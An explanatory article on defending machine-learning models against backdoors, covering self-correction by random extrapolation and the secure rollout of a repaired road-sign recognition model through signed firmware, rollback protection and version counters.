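In the lecture *Backdoors in ML*, Vafa (2026), one of the researchers, explains the idea with a faulty calculator. If you need 595 + 1431 but fear that the calculator gets this sum wrong, you can pick a random number, say 200, and have it work out 595 + 200 = 795, 1431 − 200 = 1231 and 795 + 1231 = 2026 instead. Whoever sabotaged the original sum couldn't predict these three. If the calculator gets a random 15% of its sums wrong, all three are right about 61% of the time. Repeating the process with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

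The simplest case for models is when the correct answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. If the defender doesn't trust the model's output for some input, they choose two random points on a straight line through that input, run the model on both, and extrapolate back to the input. If the model outputs 11 at four steps from the input and 13 at five steps, the answer at the input itself should be 3, even if a backdoor makes the model output 90 there. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

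The method works because each point it chooses is, on its own, distributed like an ordinary random input, so a model with high clean accuracy usually gets it right. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it evaluates the model only at points close to the input. An attacker can make the model wrong throughout the neighbourhood of one input without noticeably lowering its overall accuracy.

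The drawback is that this repair can amplify errors in the model's answers. If the answers in the example were off by 0.1 in opposite directions, at 10.9 and 13.1, the extended line would give 2.1 instead of 3, an error nine times as large. The amplification grows with the number of inputs. For 1,024 inputs, as many as the camera has pixels, the basic theorem requires the model's answers to be about 20,000 times as precise as the repaired answer needs to be. An improved version reduces this growth if the noise in the true labels is harmless. A version for curved relationships, described by polynomials, amplifies errors even more.

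Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a method that produces a whole new model instead of repairing one answer at a time. It applies when a few simple patterns in yes-or-no inputs largely determine the correct answer, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their importance on clean data.

All these methods require the model to be accurate on ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a modest number of clean samples. They also require the true relationship between inputs and answers to have the simple form that the method assumes, and the inputs to follow a known distribution, usually a uniform one. Goldwasser and colleagues treat these last two conditions as assumptions about the world that an attacker can't change.

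Road-sign recognition doesn't meet this condition, because the meaning of a sign isn't a linear function of its pixels. A random point among all possible 32-by-32 pictures also looks like static, and the camera's accuracy on real signs doesn't show how it handles static. A pressure sensor that corrects its reading for temperature might qualify, since it has few inputs and a nearly linear task. But an engineer could also retrain such a small model from scratch, unless correct measurements are expensive to obtain. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models in future.

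### Getting the fix into the field

Suppose the manufacturer has learned about the yellow square and trained a replacement for model B. Wally Rhines of Mentor told Semiconductor Engineering that a product whose behaviour has changed is "no longer verified", and that includes a product with a repaired model. ETSI recommends treating a major update as a new version of the model and repeating the security tests, but doesn't define "major". A new set of weights should count as major, even if the file is the same size and the program around it hasn't changed.

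Clean accuracy alone is a poor test of the replacement because, as Doran found, two models with similar scores can make different mistakes. If the old and new models each misread 54 of the same 1,000 signs but share only 30 of those errors, the new model misreads 24 signs that the old one read correctly. The engineer should look at those 24 before release. To check the repair, the engineer can test the new model on photographs of marked stop signs. If it reads all of 300 independent examples correctly, its attack success rate for that trigger is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure about 95% of the time. This test covers only the known trigger. The new weights also have to go through the converter and compiler again, where a tampered tool could add another backdoor.

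The manufacturer then signs the new firmware and sends it out. Power may fail halfway through the installation, so a well-designed device keeps the old version until the new one has started successfully. UN Regulation 156 requires that a car can return to its previous software or enter a safe state after a failed update. The Pico has room for both versions, since two copies of a 36.8 KB model take up less than 4% of its flash.

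An attacker with access to the camera can misuse the same feature to put model B back. Secure boot would accept the old firmware because its signature is still valid. This is why Best wants models to be fresh as well as authentic. The usual defence is to store a version counter that can only increase, so that the chip refuses anything older. The device should raise the counter only after confirming that the new version works, because it can't go back afterwards.

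ETSI also advises operators to make sure they can restore a "known good state". In the article that quotes Jammy, Winbond, a maker of memory chips, offers a similar remedy: keeping a protected copy in secure flash so that a compromised device can reset itself. Both ideas work well against an attacker who changed the model after delivery. But if the backdoor came from the training data, the protected copy contains it too, and every reset restores it.

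Some devices won't receive the fix for a long time. If 92% of 100,000 cameras install it within three months, 8,000 still have the backdoor, and an attacker who reads the public warning knows it exists. Publishing the exact trigger would help owners recognise a marked sign but would also tell everyone how to use the backdoor. ETSI requires developers to have a plan for systems they can't update. A car maker could have workshops install the new firmware at the next service, or tell drivers to switch off sign recognition until then. If a device's firmware can't be replaced, the owner can only stop relying on the model or replace the device.
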